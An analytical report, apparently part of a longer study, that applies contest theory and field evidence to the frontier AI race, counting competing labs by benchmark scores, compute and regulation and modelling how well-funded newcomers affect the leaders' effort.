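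Two small changes of wording removed the effect. When the advert contest's organisers said that one person in every ten would win, instead of the top 10%, 72.3% were willing to join the large field and 69.4% the small one. In a fifth experiment, about a walking contest, people were just as motivated in the large field as in the small one once they saw the total prize money, which was $10,000 for 2,000 people and $100 for 20. Social comparison did differ with field size in that experiment, where contestants could follow one another's progress, so Garcia and Tor's mechanism may operate in some settings.

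A company that employs people to estimate its odds would probably not make a misjudgement that disappears when someone rewords those odds. The studies also compare tens of rivals with hundreds or thousands, and none tests what happens when a fourth competitor joins three. If social comparison does matter, it should be strongest among three or four rivals who know each other by name. Yang and Chattopadhyay cite one field result that points the same way. Ku and colleagues found that bidders in auctions were more likely to exceed the limits they had set themselves when fewer bidders were competing.

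### Software and logo contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 online software contests. Contestants tended to do worse as the number of competitors grew, which suggests that they made less effort. But more competitors also made it more likely that one of them would find an exceptional solution. This gain outweighed the loss of effort only when it was unclear how to solve the problem, which matches the trade-off in Terwiesch and Xu's model of innovation contests.

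Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's later study of 755 contests has a stronger design, because the contest platform assigned the 2,775 contestants to groups at random, so differences in group size were unrelated to who was in them. With more rivals, most contestants did worse and the most skilled did better, but the response did not change steadily with skill in between. The all-pay auction with private valuations predicts a similar split.

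Both studies measure the score a solution received. List and colleagues point out that this is an output, which reflects skill and luck as well as effort. A programmer who tries harder but takes a riskier approach may get a lower score.

Daniel Gross's *Creativity Under Fire* (2020) studies commercial logo competitions, in which designers can submit several entries and receive ratings as they go. Gross used software to measure how closely each new design resembled the designer's earlier ones. Some competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their old work, but heavy competition led them to stop submitting. The number of strong rivals mattered more than the number of entrants. A lab that abandons an architecture halfway through a training run loses much more than a designer whose logo fails, because the designer can make another in an afternoon.

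### A dominant rival on the golf course

The exclusion principle concerns a contestant so strong that the others give up. The best-known field evidence comes from professional golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compares the scores of highly skilled golfers in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, by far the best player of the period. With Woods present, they took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament, out of roughly 280. The effect was larger when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared when he was playing badly. Brown found no sign that media attention or riskier play was the cause.

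Woods chose which tournaments to enter, so the comparison depends on adjusting properly for differences between courses and events. Connolly and Rendleman argued that the evidence was not robust to data corrections or other reasonable statistical models. An effect of less than one stroke in 280 is small enough for data corrections and modeling choices to matter.

Even if Brown is right, the result does not confirm the exclusion principle, because the lottery contest also predicts that rivals try harder without the strongest contestant. The principle depends on whether their extra effort exceeds the effort the strongest contestant would have made, which Brown did not measure. Fehr and Schmid did measure total effort in a laboratory experiment, and it was higher when the strongest bidder took part.

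### Whole industries

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2005) compared the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, which it used as a measure of competition. It gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower on either side, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

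They explain this by how far apart the firms are. When rivals are nearly level, more competition lowers the profits of staying level, so each firm tries harder to get ahead. When one firm leads, more competition lowers the profits a follower could earn by catching up, so the follower tries less hard. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and discouraged followers, and the second effect outweighs the first.

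Later work has not always found the same shape. Hashmi (2013) used data on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship. We can't learn much from either study about the number of firms itself, because low profit margins can result from many rivals or from just two firms selling almost identical products.

Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the makers of hard disk drives from 1996 to 2016, when mergers and exits reduced the industry to three firms. They built a model in which firms decide in each period whether to invest in better technology, merge, leave or carry on as before, and estimated its costs and profits from the industry's history. In the model, innovation rises as the first few rivals are added and then levels off, instead of falling as it would in an upside-down U.

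This result depends more on the model than the software and laboratory results do. The industry consolidated only once, so nobody can observe what the same firms would have done with one more or one fewer rival. The model estimates this from assumptions, including one about how well firms foresee the effects of their decisions.

### Which setting is closest to frontier AI?

The hard disk industry is the closest match to frontier AI. A handful of companies invested heavily for two decades, watched one another's products, and could buy a rival or be driven out. The plateau suggests that going from one serious competitor to three matters much more than going from five to seven. But disk makers sold a familiar product to known customers, and none expected winning one round to bring a lasting lead. AI labs that expect such a lead are in a more decisive contest, where a firm that falls behind has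 more reason to give up.

The software contests are a better guide to how contestants of different ability respond, and their random assignment makes them the most trustworthy field evidence here. If AI labs responded the same way, a new competitor would make the strongest lab work harder and the weaker ones ease off. But labs commit money years ahead to a race that may not be repeated, while a programmer risks only a few hours and can enter another contest the next week.

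The laboratory contests have about as many players as the frontier AI race, but their stakes are very different. Participants spend money they have just been given, and the experimenter keeps them from going bankrupt. Investors and lenders should restrain a company that kept losing money as the groups of nine did, though they may be slow to do so while everyone expects a very large prize. The comparison between two and four players is probably the most useful one for AI, because mistakes distorted it less. Going from two players to four reduced individual effort by only about a third as much as theory predicts, and total effort rose by 81% instead of the predicted 50%.

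## How many contestants are in the frontier AI race?

In a lottery contest, five equal contestants together spend 80% of the prize's value, while two spend 50%. Anyone who applies such a model to AI therefore has to decide how many labs are racing. For 2026, the count ranges from two to more than eight across reasonable tests.

### Labs close to the best model

One way to count the contestants is by how close each lab's best model comes to the best in the world. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models, combines its tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), dated 17 July, gives Anthropic's best model 60, OpenAI's 59 and that of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI 57. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) had 54, and Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai had 51 each. Three labs were within three points of the top score,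 four within six points and six within nine.

The count also depends on what the index measures. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the table as it stood on 7 June, when four labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) were within five points of the top score and at least eight were within ten. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own. On the new scale, only Anthropic and OpenAI had been within five points of the top in early June, so the change of test alone removed Google and Alibaba from the count.

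Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put OpenAI's newer model and Anthropic's at 53 each, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had therefore dropped to 47. By late November, after another revision, GPT-6 Astra had risen to 57.

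Even on one version of the index, a model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57 for the highest effort setting and 43 for the lowest. That 14-point gap is larger than the nine points between the first and sixth labs in July. The index also leaves out unreleased models, so it can understate a lab that withholds its best one.

How close a lab must be to count as a contestant depends on how decisive the race is. A lab three points behind has little chance if customers always choose the best model, but a lab several points behind can still win customers who also care about cost and reliability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that competition is shifting towards cost and reliability as the gaps between top models shrink. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and cost about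 half as much per task.

### Labs that publish their models

Several labs near the top, mostly Chinese ones, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers often measure how far these models trail closed ones by how long they take to reach the same score.

On the July version of the index, no model scored above 56 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3 reached 57 on 16 July, about five weeks later. According to Willison, Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, which would make the lag almost seven weeks for anyone who wanted to run the model themselves.

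This measurement makes the lag look small because it was taken just after a strong open-weight release. GPT-6 Astra came out seven weeks later and scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been two points ahead of Kimi K3. The lag therefore varies with each lab's release schedule, and one pair of dates can't show whether it is shrinking.

These labs are close enough behind the leaders to compete for customers today. Being close helps them less if the prize is a lasting lead, for example from being the first to automate AI research. A lab seven weeks behind could get there first only if the leaders stumbled.

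### Labs with the most chips

Index scores measure results, but contest theory needs a measure of effort, and computing power is closer to that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five labs were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
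| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google DeepMind's interval is wide because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and products such as advertising. Google had the second-largest supply of any lab by these estimates, yet in July it was not among the six labs with a model above 50 on the index. Moonshot, which is not one of the five, had the third-best model. Google has since released Gemini 4 models, so its position may have changed, but the July result shows that computing power is a poor guide to the ranking at any one moment.

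These figures include chips that serve paying customers, which don't count as effort in the contest. Epoch AI reports that research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If they took two thirds of Anthropic's, as the estimate from its stock-market filing suggests for early 2026, OpenAI would have had roughly 870,000 chips for research and training and Anthropic roughly 790,000. That would make them nearly equal contestants, although OpenAI's total was almost 50% larger.

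Counting only the labs that own their computing hardware gives a much shorter list. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta run leading labs on their own chips, and SpaceXAI built its own data centres. This count would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which led the index for most of 2026, because they rent nearly everything they use.

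### Labs that laws and agreements cover

Lawmakers need a definition that a court can apply, so they usually count the operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

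Developers rarely publish their training totals, but we can work out how hard the California threshold is to reach. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had roughly that many chips at the end of 2023. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in the table, could now do it in three days with all its chips.

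All five have therefore very likely crossed the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more labs as chips become cheaper, whereas the number of labs near the top of an index can rise or fall. Counting the labs above a legal threshold is useful for deciding who must report to a regulator, but it can't show whether more labs are competing at the front.

Alibaba and Xiaomi easily meet the revenue condition because they are large companies that sell many other things, while an independent lab with an equally good model might not meet it.

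The White House Accord of September 2026 covers the fewest labs. Apart from the chipmaker Nvidia, the signatories Gan lists are the five labs that Epoch AI tracks. No Chinese or European lab signed.

The table below applies the tests to eleven labs. Where a lab's best score isn't listed, the table gives the smallest gap consistent with the published rankings.

| Lab | Points behind the leader, 7 June (old index) | Points behind the leader, 17 July (new index) | Chips in use, end of 2025 | Trained above 10²⁶ operations? | Signed the accord? |
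|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | 1.2 | 1 | 1.74 million | Very likely | Yes |
| Anthropic (US) | 0 | 0 | 1.19 million | Very likely | Yes |
| Google (US) | 4.2 | At least 10 | 1.58 million | Very likely | Yes |
| Meta (US) | At least 9.9 | 9 | 1.00 million | Very likely | Yes |
| xAI / SpaceXAI (US) | 8.2 | 6 | 0.62 million | Very likely | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | 9.9 | At least 10 | No estimate | Unclear | No |
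| Alibaba (China) | 4.8 | At least 10 | No estimate | Unclear | No |
| Moonshot AI (China) | At least 9.9 | 3 | No estimate | Unclear | No |
| Z.ai (China) | At least 9.9 | 9 | No estimate | Unclear | No |
| Xiaomi (China) | 7.6 | At least 10 | No estimate | Unclear | No |
| Mistral (France) | At least 9.9 | At least 10 | No estimate | Unclear | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic do well in every column. Mistral is the clearest outsider. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 in early November, on a version of the index where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

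### Counting countries instead of companies

Politicians who speak of an AI race often mean one with two contestants, the United States and China. There is some basis for this. Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Of the eight labs known to be within ten points of the top in June, four were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and four Chinese (Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek). The two countries look much less equal in chips, since the five labs that Epoch AI considers best supplied are all American.

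Treating a country as one contestant assumes that its labs act together. American labs compete with one another for customers, staff and chips, so the threat of losing to China is only one of the pressures on them. If the US government took over the labs' decisions, two would be the better count of contestants. In a lottery contest with equal contestants, replacing five labs with two national projects would reduce total effort but increase the effort of each contestant.

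Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the two-country picture for a different reason. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that neither military nor commercial AI has one. They also argue that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach within four months. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own.

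If Arbel and Tokson are right, an extra American lab also helps Chinese labs by giving them one more source to learn from. They accept that leads based on industrial capacity can last for decades, so their argument is weaker for chips and data centres than for ideas.

### The effective number of contestants

A simple count treats a lab with 600,000 chips the same as one with 1.7 million. Economists who study market concentration deal with this by calculating an effective number: one divided by the sum of the squared shares,

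N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

If five labs each have a 20% share, the formula gives 5. If one lab had 80% and the other four had 5% each, it would give about 1.5, because the large lab would dominate.

The five labs in Epoch AI's table hold 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10% of their combined computing power. The squares of these shares add up to 0.222, which makes the effective number 4.5. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its interval, the effective number would still be 4.1. Including labs missing from the table would raise the effective number. Five more labs with 100,000 chips each would bring it to 5.2.

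So by computing power, the race has the equivalent of four to five equal contestants, or slightly more. This is close to the simple count of five because none of them is far ahead of the rest.

Labs with very unequal shares of computing power may still value winning by similar amounts. If computing power were the only effort and the race were a lottery contest, OpenAI would win 28% of the time and SpaceXAI 10%. A contestant's chance of winning such a contest is 1 minus total effort divided by the value it places on winning. OpenAI would therefore value winning only about 26% more than SpaceXAI does, although it uses almost three times as many chips. A small change in what SpaceXAI's owners expect to gain could thus move it a long way up or down the table.

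### Has the number grown since 2023?

More labs have models near the top than in 2023, though the number seems to change from month to month. Artificial Analysis reports that one or two labs at a time have led its index for most of the period since late 2022. In January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a near tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which scored 50, 49 and 48. By July, six labs were within nine points of each other. In September, two labs shared first place.

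The evidence on computing power covers fewer labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 chips to OpenAI's 384,000 at the end of 2024, or 54% as many, and 68% as many a year later. For these two labs alone, the effective number of contestants rose from 1.84 to 1.93. Calculated from their reported spending on rented computing power, the number is lower but also rose, from 1.65 in 2024 to 1.71 in 2025. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic, its closest independent rival, has therefore been shrinking, though both estimates depend on leaks and press reports.

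At the same time, the leaders are widening their lead over everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two labs that together start with 20% and quadruple their chips every year, while the world total triples, have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to stay that simple, but it expects the market to consolidate.

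If that happens, a new lab could get chips only by outbidding the leaders. Techniques spread and older chips remain available, so six or more labs might still have a good model, but the number able to train the largest models might fall to two or three.

### When two labs count as less than two

Labs in this race also own parts of one another and sell one another chips. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic. When Google's own lab wins customers from Anthropic, those shares lose some value, which should make Google compete slightly less hard.

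The lottery contest shows how much less. Suppose n labs value the prize equally at V, and lab A owns a fraction s of lab B. Let X be total effort, Y the effort of everyone except A, and x_B the effort of B. An extra unit of effort by A raises its own expected winnings by V · Y/X² and lowers B's by V · x_B/X², of which A bears the fraction s. A's best choice therefore satisfies

V(Y − s · x_B)/X² = 1.

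For every other lab the condition is the usual one, without the term in s. Comparing the two shows that A spends only (1 − s) times as much as each of the others. Total effort is then

X = V(1 − 1/(n − s)),

which is exactly what n − s equal contestants would spend. With a 10% stake, two labs behave like 1.9, and total effort for a prize of 100 falls from 50 to 47.4. Five labs behave like 4.9, and it falls only from 80 to 79.6.

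Minority stakes therefore change the count much less than a merger does, and less than differences in size between labs do. The calculation also assumes that A's managers care about the value of A's shares in B, which may not be true of the researchers who run Google's lab. An outside investor with shares in two labs, such as a pension fund, does not compete in the race itself, so its holdings matter only if it can influence how hard the labs compete.

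A shared cloud supplier does not by itself reduce the number of contestants, because it earns more when the labs it serves spend more. Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, all supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. But when chips are scarce, each lab's order leaves fewer for the other. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If supply could not grow, extra spending by the labs would raise prices without adding computing power to the race.

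A supplier that is also a rival has mixed incentives. Anthropic pays its cloud partners a share of what they earn from selling its models. According to Epoch AI's documentation, these payments were a reported $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Google receives only part of that money, so the payments should affect its incentives less than an 8% stake would.

The larger example is SpaceXAI, which agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-of-2025 figures would lower the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2. SpaceXAI would remain a contestant, and it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But every chip it uses for its own research now costs it the rent a rival would pay, so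 effort is more expensive for SpaceXAI than for a lab that could not rent out its chips.

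## What does a late, well-funded entrant do to the leaders' effort?

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Elon Musk announced a new lab called xAI. Three years later it had one of the six highest-scoring models. Most of the contest models so far assume that all contestants choose their effort at the same time, but a newcomer like xAI can see what the leaders have done before it commits its money. The leaders can also expect newcomers and prepare for them. Whether the leaders then put in more or less effort depends on how strong the newcomer is and how easily it can copy them.

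### Keeping a rival out

Suppose a leader in a lottery contest for a prize worth 100 chooses its effort x, and one equal rival sees x before choosing its own effort. The rival's best reply is 10√x − x, so total effort is 10√x. The leader therefore wins with probability √x/10, and its average gain after subtracting its effort is 10√x − x. This gain is largest when x is 25, and the rival's best reply is then also 25.

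Moving first makes no difference here, since each contestant would also spend 25 if they moved at the same time. *Sequential rent seeking* (Glazer and Hassin, 2000) points out that this follows from the analysis in Linster's *Stackelberg Rent-Seeking* (1993).

An entry cost can make it worthwhile for the leader to keep the rival out. If the leader spends x, the rival can earn at most (10 − √x)² before paying the entry cost. With an entry cost of 4, the rival can't profit once the leader spends 64. The leader then wins for certain and gains 36 instead of 25, and it alone spends more than the two contestants would have spent together.

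| Entry cost | Effort that keeps the rival out | Leader's gain from keeping it out | Leader's best choice | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 19 | Accept the rival | 50 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | Keep it out | 64 |
| 9 | 49 | 51 | Keep it out | 49 |
| 16 | 36 | 64 | Keep it out | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | Keep it out | 25 |

Deterring the entrant is worthwhile for the leaders once the entry cost exceeds about 1.8. Deterrence also raises total effort above the 50 that two contestants would spend, until the entry cost reaches about 8.6.

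An effort of 64 by the leader keeps out any number of equal rivals, because a rival that could only break even alone against the leader would lose money if others joined too. With an entry cost of 4, if everyone had moved at the same time, five contestants would have entered and spent a total of 80. Deterrence therefore lowers total effort from 80 to 64. *Intensity of Competition, Entry and Entry Deterrence in Rent Seeking Contests* (Gradstein, 1995) studies entry deterrence to explain why contests usually have few participants.

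Deterrence works only if the leader can't take its effort back. Otherwise, the rival would enter, expecting the leader to then cut its spending to 25. Glazer and Hassin also rule out empty threats, such as a firm's promise to spend a million dollars if its rival spends anything. Contracts for computing capacity that a lab can't cancel are a more believable commitment. But labs have ordinary reasons to secure chips early, so such contracts don't show that they intend to deter anyone.

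### When the newcomer has more money

A higher valuation can again represent generous backers. Suppose the leader values the prize at 100, the newcomer values it at v, and there is no entry cost. If the leader moves first, it should spend 2,500/v when v is at least 50, and v when v is below 50.

| Newcomer's valuation | Leader's effort if both move together | Leader's effort if it moves first | Newcomer's effort if it moves second | Total effort if the leader moves first |
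|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 22.2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 23.4 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 400 | 16 | 6.3 | 43.8 | 50 |

The leader spends most when the newcomer is about half as strong as it is, because spending 50 then leaves the newcomer with no profitable reply. A much richer newcomer would respond to extra effort by spending more itself, so the leader does better by holding back. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) finds more generally that a favourite that can commit in advance spends more than it would if both moved at the same time, and an underdog spends less.

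The lower half of the table needs a correction for AI, because a lab can prove what it has spent but can hardly prove that it won't spend more. Overspending to discourage a weaker rival is therefore more credible than holding back to placate a stronger one. If the leader could add to its effort after a newcomer with a valuation of 200 arrived, it would end up spending 22.2, as if both had moved at the same time, and total effort would be 66.7.

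The all-pay auction gives more extreme results. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) divides contestants into early and late movers. If a leader who values the prize at 100 faces a late newcomer who values it at 60, the leader immediately puts in an effort of 60 and the newcomer gives up. If they had moved together, the leader's effort would have averaged only 30. But if the newcomer values the prize more, the leader makes no effort, because the newcomer would outdo any effort worth making. The newcomer then wins with almost no effort.

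Konrad and Leininger also let contestants choose when to move, and find that the strongest typically prefers to go last. But in their model the last mover can respond immediately. An AI lab that waits to see what its rivals do needs months or years to build data centres and train models, and the leaders sell their products in the meantime.

### Several leaders and one latecomer

If m equal leaders move together and one equal newcomer follows, total effort in the lottery contest is 100 × (1 − 1/(2m)). Because the newcomer chooses its best reply, the leaders' combined effort is the square of this total divided by 100.

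| Leaders | Each leader, no newcomer | Each leader, newcomer moves at the same time | Each leader, newcomer moves later | Newcomer's effort when it moves later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 18.75 | 23.1 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 9 |

A third contestant reduces the effort of the other two if it arrives when they do, but increases their effort if they expect it to arrive later. With two leaders, an extra unit of effort from either cuts the newcomer's effort by a third of a unit, which gives the leaders an additional incentive to put in more. This incentive weakens as the number of leaders grows.

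If the newcomer is rich enough, the leaders spend less instead of more. A newcomer makes two leaders spend more only if it values the prize at most 12.5% more than they do. If it values the prize at 200, compared with the leaders' 100, and the leaders can add to their effort later, each leader spends 16 instead of 25. Total effort still rises from 50 to 80, because the newcomer spends 48.

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) proves that in a lottery contest with at least three equal contestants, total effort rises whenever later contestants can see more of what earlier ones have spent. Five contestants who move one after another spend more in total than 23 who move at the same time. Earlier movers spend more and earn more than later ones.

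Leaders still do worse by moving early than they would if nobody saw anyone else's effort. Glazer and Hassin calculate that three contestants moving in turn spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7. Their total effort is 78.9, compared with 66.7 if they moved at the same time, and even the first mover's average gain is 9.6 instead of 11.1. So a regulator who wants less effort might prefer labs to keep their spending plans private, even if openness about their abilities or the number of projects would reduce effort.

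These results assume that each contestant chooses its effort once. But labs revise their plans continually, and the leaders may not know that a newcomer is coming, in which case it cannot have made them spend more in advance.

### When the newcomer can copy

Copying makes deterrence much harder. Suppose a newcomer gains the equivalent of a tenth of the leader's effort by studying its published work or its products. Even if the newcomer adds no effort of its own, it accounts for 0.1 of every 1.1 units of total effort, so it wins about 9% of the time. That chance is worth 9.1, more than the entry cost of 4, however much the leader spends. Once the newcomer can copy about 4% of the leader's effort, the leader can't deter it by spending more.

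Newcomers may also get more progress from each dollar because the leaders have already shown what works. A small advantage of this kind can make a leader spend more to keep a newcomer out, but a larger one makes it give up and spend less. With an entry cost of 4, the leader can still keep out a newcomer that gets 20% more progress per dollar than it does, but it must spend 77. At 25%, it would have to spend 80 and would gain only 20, no more than if it let the newcomer in. Above 25%, the leader stops trying to deter entry, and its spending drops from 80 to between 20 and 25.

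Arbel and Tokson describe how this happens in AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but the release showed other labs that longer reasoning worked, so they could concentrate on that approach.

Hinnosaar cites evidence that earlier entrants tend to hold larger market shares in other markets, such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and consumer goods. The difference in AI may be that knowledge leaks faster.

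*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes distillation, a form of copying in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In the paper's economic model, the copy never becomes as good as the original but can undercut it on price. Sen, Wu and Ziani show that a large enough penalty stops distillation if the leader can detect it, but users may then pay monopoly prices. A leader that can't detect distillation can release a cheap distilled version of its own model, which may drive the newcomer out or lead it to copy less.

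Responding with a cheaper model rather than a better one adds little to the race at the frontier. Sen and colleagues hold the quality of the leader's original model fixed, so their results don't show whether distillation makes the leader invest less in its next one. That would depend on how long the leader has before others catch up. Instant copying removes the reward for speed in Gan's model, but a delay restores part of it because the leader stays ahead until the copies appear.

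### What newcomers have achieved

The newcomers of the last few years vary a great deal in money and results.

| Newcomer | Started | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Two rounds of $6 billion in 2024 | Grok 3 ranked among the best models in February 2025, after 19 months |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Backing from the hedge fund High-Flyer | R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, after about a year and a half |
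| Meta's superintelligence unit | June 2025 | Meta's own funds, including $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI | Meta was nine points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $3 billion by late 2025 | No product by late 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | A service for adapting existing models, released in October 2025 |
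| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2 billion in October 2025 | No frontier model when it raised the money |

Money alone doesn't explain who reached the front. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and chip purchases, so the full cost was much higher. But DeepSeek got close to the front without raising billions from outside investors, while Meta was still behind a year after spending much more. None of the three start-ups at the bottom of the table was among the six labs with a model above 50 on the index in July 2026.

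### How the leaders reacted

The best-documented reaction is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward and that it was invigorating to have a new competitor. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but this does not show that it sped up, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks.

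A smaller change is easier to trace to DeepSeek. R1 showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI's models had hidden theirs. On 31 January, Altman told users that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning and credited R1 for the change of mind. OpenAI began doing so within a week. This product change is weak evidence of how much the company spent on research.

Other labs reacted to R1. Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Meta announced on 24 January that it would spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025, but a budget of that size could hardly be a response to a model released four days earlier.

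Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Such controls raise a newcomer's costs. In the lottery contest example with one rival, raising the entry cost from 4 to 16 lets the leader keep the rival out by spending 36 instead of 64. A leader that can make entry more expensive therefore has less need to race.

Leaders can also raise entry costs by making it harder for rivals to raise money. In October 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five rivals, including xAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. This was four months before Grok 3, so fear of newcomers may affect the leaders well before the newcomers have a strong model. The releases that followed Grok 3 are weaker evidence of this effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, for example,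 but Altman had already announced it.

Meta's entry into the market for star researchers directly affected pay. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and *Wired* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, then told employees the company was reviewing their pay. Higher salaries count as effort when effort is measured by spending, but as with scarce chips, much of the extra spending may raise prices without producing more research.

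Leaders responded to the start-ups mainly by hiring their people. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in mid-2025. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, also left for Meta that October, and two of the company's other co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Each departure weakens a possible rival, but the prospect of a generous offer from a leader also makes founding a start-up less risky, which may attract more newcomers.

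Some newcomers may also compete less directly. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models when developers who divide their investment among several capabilities specialise and when they all pursue the same ones. A start-up that helps customers adapt existing models, as Thinking Machines did with its first product, puts less pressure on the leaders than one that trains a rival to their best model.

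No public record shows a leader increasing its research budget because of a particular newcomer. Labs rarely explain their budgets, which would have grown quickly in these years anyway, so it is unclear whether newcomers raised the leaders' total effort. The evidence is clearer that newcomers affected prices, pay and product features.

### Newcomers who enter to stop someone else winning

Some founders want to win and also care who wins if they don't. Aidt's (1997) *Strategic Entry, Rent-Seeking and Transfers* studies contests in which the losers pay for the winner's prize, even if they never entered. Lobbyists then have reason to enter both to win the prize and to avoid paying for someone else's.

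A founder who believes that a rival's victory would be dangerous is in a similar position. Suppose the newcomer values winning at 100 and would also lose 50 if the leader won, so its total stake is 150. With an entry cost of 4, the leader would have to spend 105 to keep this newcomer out, which is more than the prize is worth to the leader. So in a race that people describe as a matter of survival, leaders may be unable to keep newcomers out by spending.

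### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A newcomer can also affect how much safety work the leaders are willing to give up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models with dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

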